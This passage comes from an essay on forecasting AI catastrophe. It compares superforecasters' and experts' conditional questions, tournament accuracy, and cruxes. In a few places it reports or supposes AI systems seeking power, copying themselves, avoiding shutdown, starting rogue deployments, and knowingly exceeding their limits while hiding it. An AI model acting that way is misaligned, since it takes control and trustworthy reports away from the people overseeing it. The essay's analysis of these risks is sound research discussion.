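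| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power (2050) | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| Spending on AI is high, experts find alignment very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention (2070) | 1.3 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
| No AI system has both general abilities and good results on tests of alignment (2070) | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

The superforecasters' two highest scores depend largely on single respondents. The person who would go from 0.1% to 10% was answering the question about people losing access to money and voting. That answer raised the question's average to 3.6%, from about 0.5% among the other seven respondents. None of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant, so the rankings could easily change with more respondents.

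The last row is interesting despite its low score among superforecasters, because the two groups could move further apart even if they agree on the answer. If nobody has built a capable and aligned AI by 2070, the experts would be more worried and the superforecasters less. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI is probably a world without any AGI.

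The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, and chance would produce a difference that large only about 2.5% of the time. But the comparison favours the interview questions, because the same superforecasters had already helped pick the most informative ones, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. Two interview questions that the researchers drew at random from the lower half of their list scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the popular questions. The interviews may have produced a few very good questions among many ordinary ones.

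Seven of the superforecasters then considered every combination of answers to four top questions, which were the first three in the table and one about whether extinction-level pathogens are feasible. The group's average probability of extinction would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did. The 10% figure assumes an AI disaster that killed a million people, yet it is still lower than the 17% the experts already gave.

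In August 2024, the institute put four of the project's questions and the question about extinction on Metaculus, in a series called *Conditional Trees* (2024). In Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, 12 forecasters gave a median chance of 70% to a shutdown because of power-seeking behaviour. If such a shutdown happens, someone who agrees with that figure can multiply their probability of extinction by at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. They could lower it by a much larger factor if no such shutdown happened, but they would have to wait until 2050 to find out.

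### Rigour against relevance

Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and the scores from the conditional trees project show how steep it can be. The superforecasters' average score was 0.00% for a question about language models playing chess and 0.02% for one about RoboCup, a robot football competition. Both questions would be fairly easy to settle. The highest-scoring question asks whether AI has killed over a million people without any human intending it, and then asks a panel whether the world's response has noticeably reduced the danger. People could dispute the first part for years, and the second is close to a judgement on the outcome itself.

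The experts also expected to learn much more from questions with later deadlines. Questions with deadlines in 2040 or later provided 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.63% for those with a 2030 deadline. But a government that relied on the later questions would have to wait an extra ten to forty years for the answers, which might then come too late to inform its decisions.

A few questions do fairly well on both counts. One is whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years until 2030, which can be settled mostly through accounting. It provided 1.7% of the maximum for the superforecasters and 0.6% for the experts. Karger and colleagues would supplement objective scores with other measures, such as reciprocal scoring, rather than replace them.

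### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to trust

Questions with early deadlines could also give us a reason to trust some forecasters on the final question, if the people who forecast the next few years best also agreed about the risk of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the 2022 forecasts with the outcomes. Of the four AI results, three were scores on tests of language models: MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

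| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts were also more worried about extinction, and these results give some reason to trust them more about AI. How much more depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should then be about 98% confident that the experts had the better picture of AI progress. But the same advances in language models probably produced most of these results. If the four count as a single result, the ratio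 is about 2.5, and that confidence drops to 72%.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. For example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one based on no change and one that extended the current trend.

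Across all participants, the correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero, so readers can't use the short-run scores to decide whether 0.38% or 3% is the better forecast of extinction from AI. Accuracy over three years may be unrelated to judgement about 2100, or 38 questions on topics from hydrogen prices to bioweapons may be too few and too varied to show a connection. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

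To follow such forecasts over time, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. Some forecasters have continued to underestimate progress since then. METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures the length of task that a system can complete 80% of the time. According to gentic.news (2026), leading superforecasters predicted in early May 2026 that this length would reach three to four hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model reached that level before the end of May. This is only one forecast from a secondary report, but the error is in the same direction as those of 2022.

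### From capability to catastrophe

Results like these are much better evidence of when transformative AI will arrive than of whether it will go badly. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If faster progress raised that to 100%, and the sceptic's conditional probability of catastrophe stayed the same, the overall forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%. This may be why the participants found that progress in many AI capabilities, though much discussed, wasn't a strong crux.

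News about capabilities changes someone's P(bad | T) only through their theory of what makes AI dangerous, and the two sides don't share a theory. For example, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents can recreate complex programs that would take people weeks to write. Someone who thinks alignment is much harder than capability will conclude that there is less time left to solve alignment. Someone who thinks people learn to control technology by using it may be reassured that such powerful agents are in use and civilisation hasn't collapsed. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests one way for two people to locate their disagreement, which is for each to put their own probabilities into the other's chain of reasoning. If their answers still differ, they disagree about the probabilities and not just about which chain to use.

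Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour come closer to testing the theories. The sceptics said real demonstrations would change their forecasts more readily than arguments would. One of the best cruxes for 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group would be relieved if the answer were no, because AI would have progressed for years without these abilities appearing.

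Nobody appears to have declared that question resolved. METR assessed AI companies' internal agents in early 2026 and found that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against shutdown, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. That seems to meet only part of the crux. METR's June report also rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to hide this. Such incidents could reasonably make a forecaster more worried even while the formal question remains open.

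Some people have changed their forecasts, though not because of this crux. Two of the superforecasters in the conditional trees project raised their probability of extinction between July 2023 and the first half of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the meantime or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios may have led to the increases. The other five who took part in both surveys didn't change their forecasts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher describes revising his views after several new models beat his expectations, but his evidence is about how well AI can write software, not whether it will turn against people.

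There seems to be no published case of a participant in the adversarial collaboration changing a forecast because a crux resolved. When the 2030 deadlines pass, the institute could ask the same people for new forecasts and compare the changes with those they had predicted. A forecaster who expected to go from 10% to 30% might go only to 12%, perhaps because she had learned other, reassuring things in the meantime or had been wrong about what would change her mind. Another crux, which both groups found highly informative, was whether a participant's own peers would change their forecasts. If everyone waits for their peers to change first, a warning could shift forecasts less than each of them predicted.

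Questions that resolve sooner are even less able to stand in for the judgment of whether the outcome is bad. The conditional trees all lead to a question about extinction, so they leave out the comfortable AI rule that Ben fears. Adding that outcome wouldn't settle his disagreement with Anna about whether it is bad. Suppose that by 2030 AI systems are running several national budgets well. Anna and Ben both respond by raising the chance of AI rule over prosperous humans, given transformative AI, from 20% to 40%, and leave extinction at 5%. Ben's conditional probability of a bad outcome rises from 25% to 45%, while Anna's stays at 5%. The gap between their forecasts doubles even though they agree on how likely each outcome has become.
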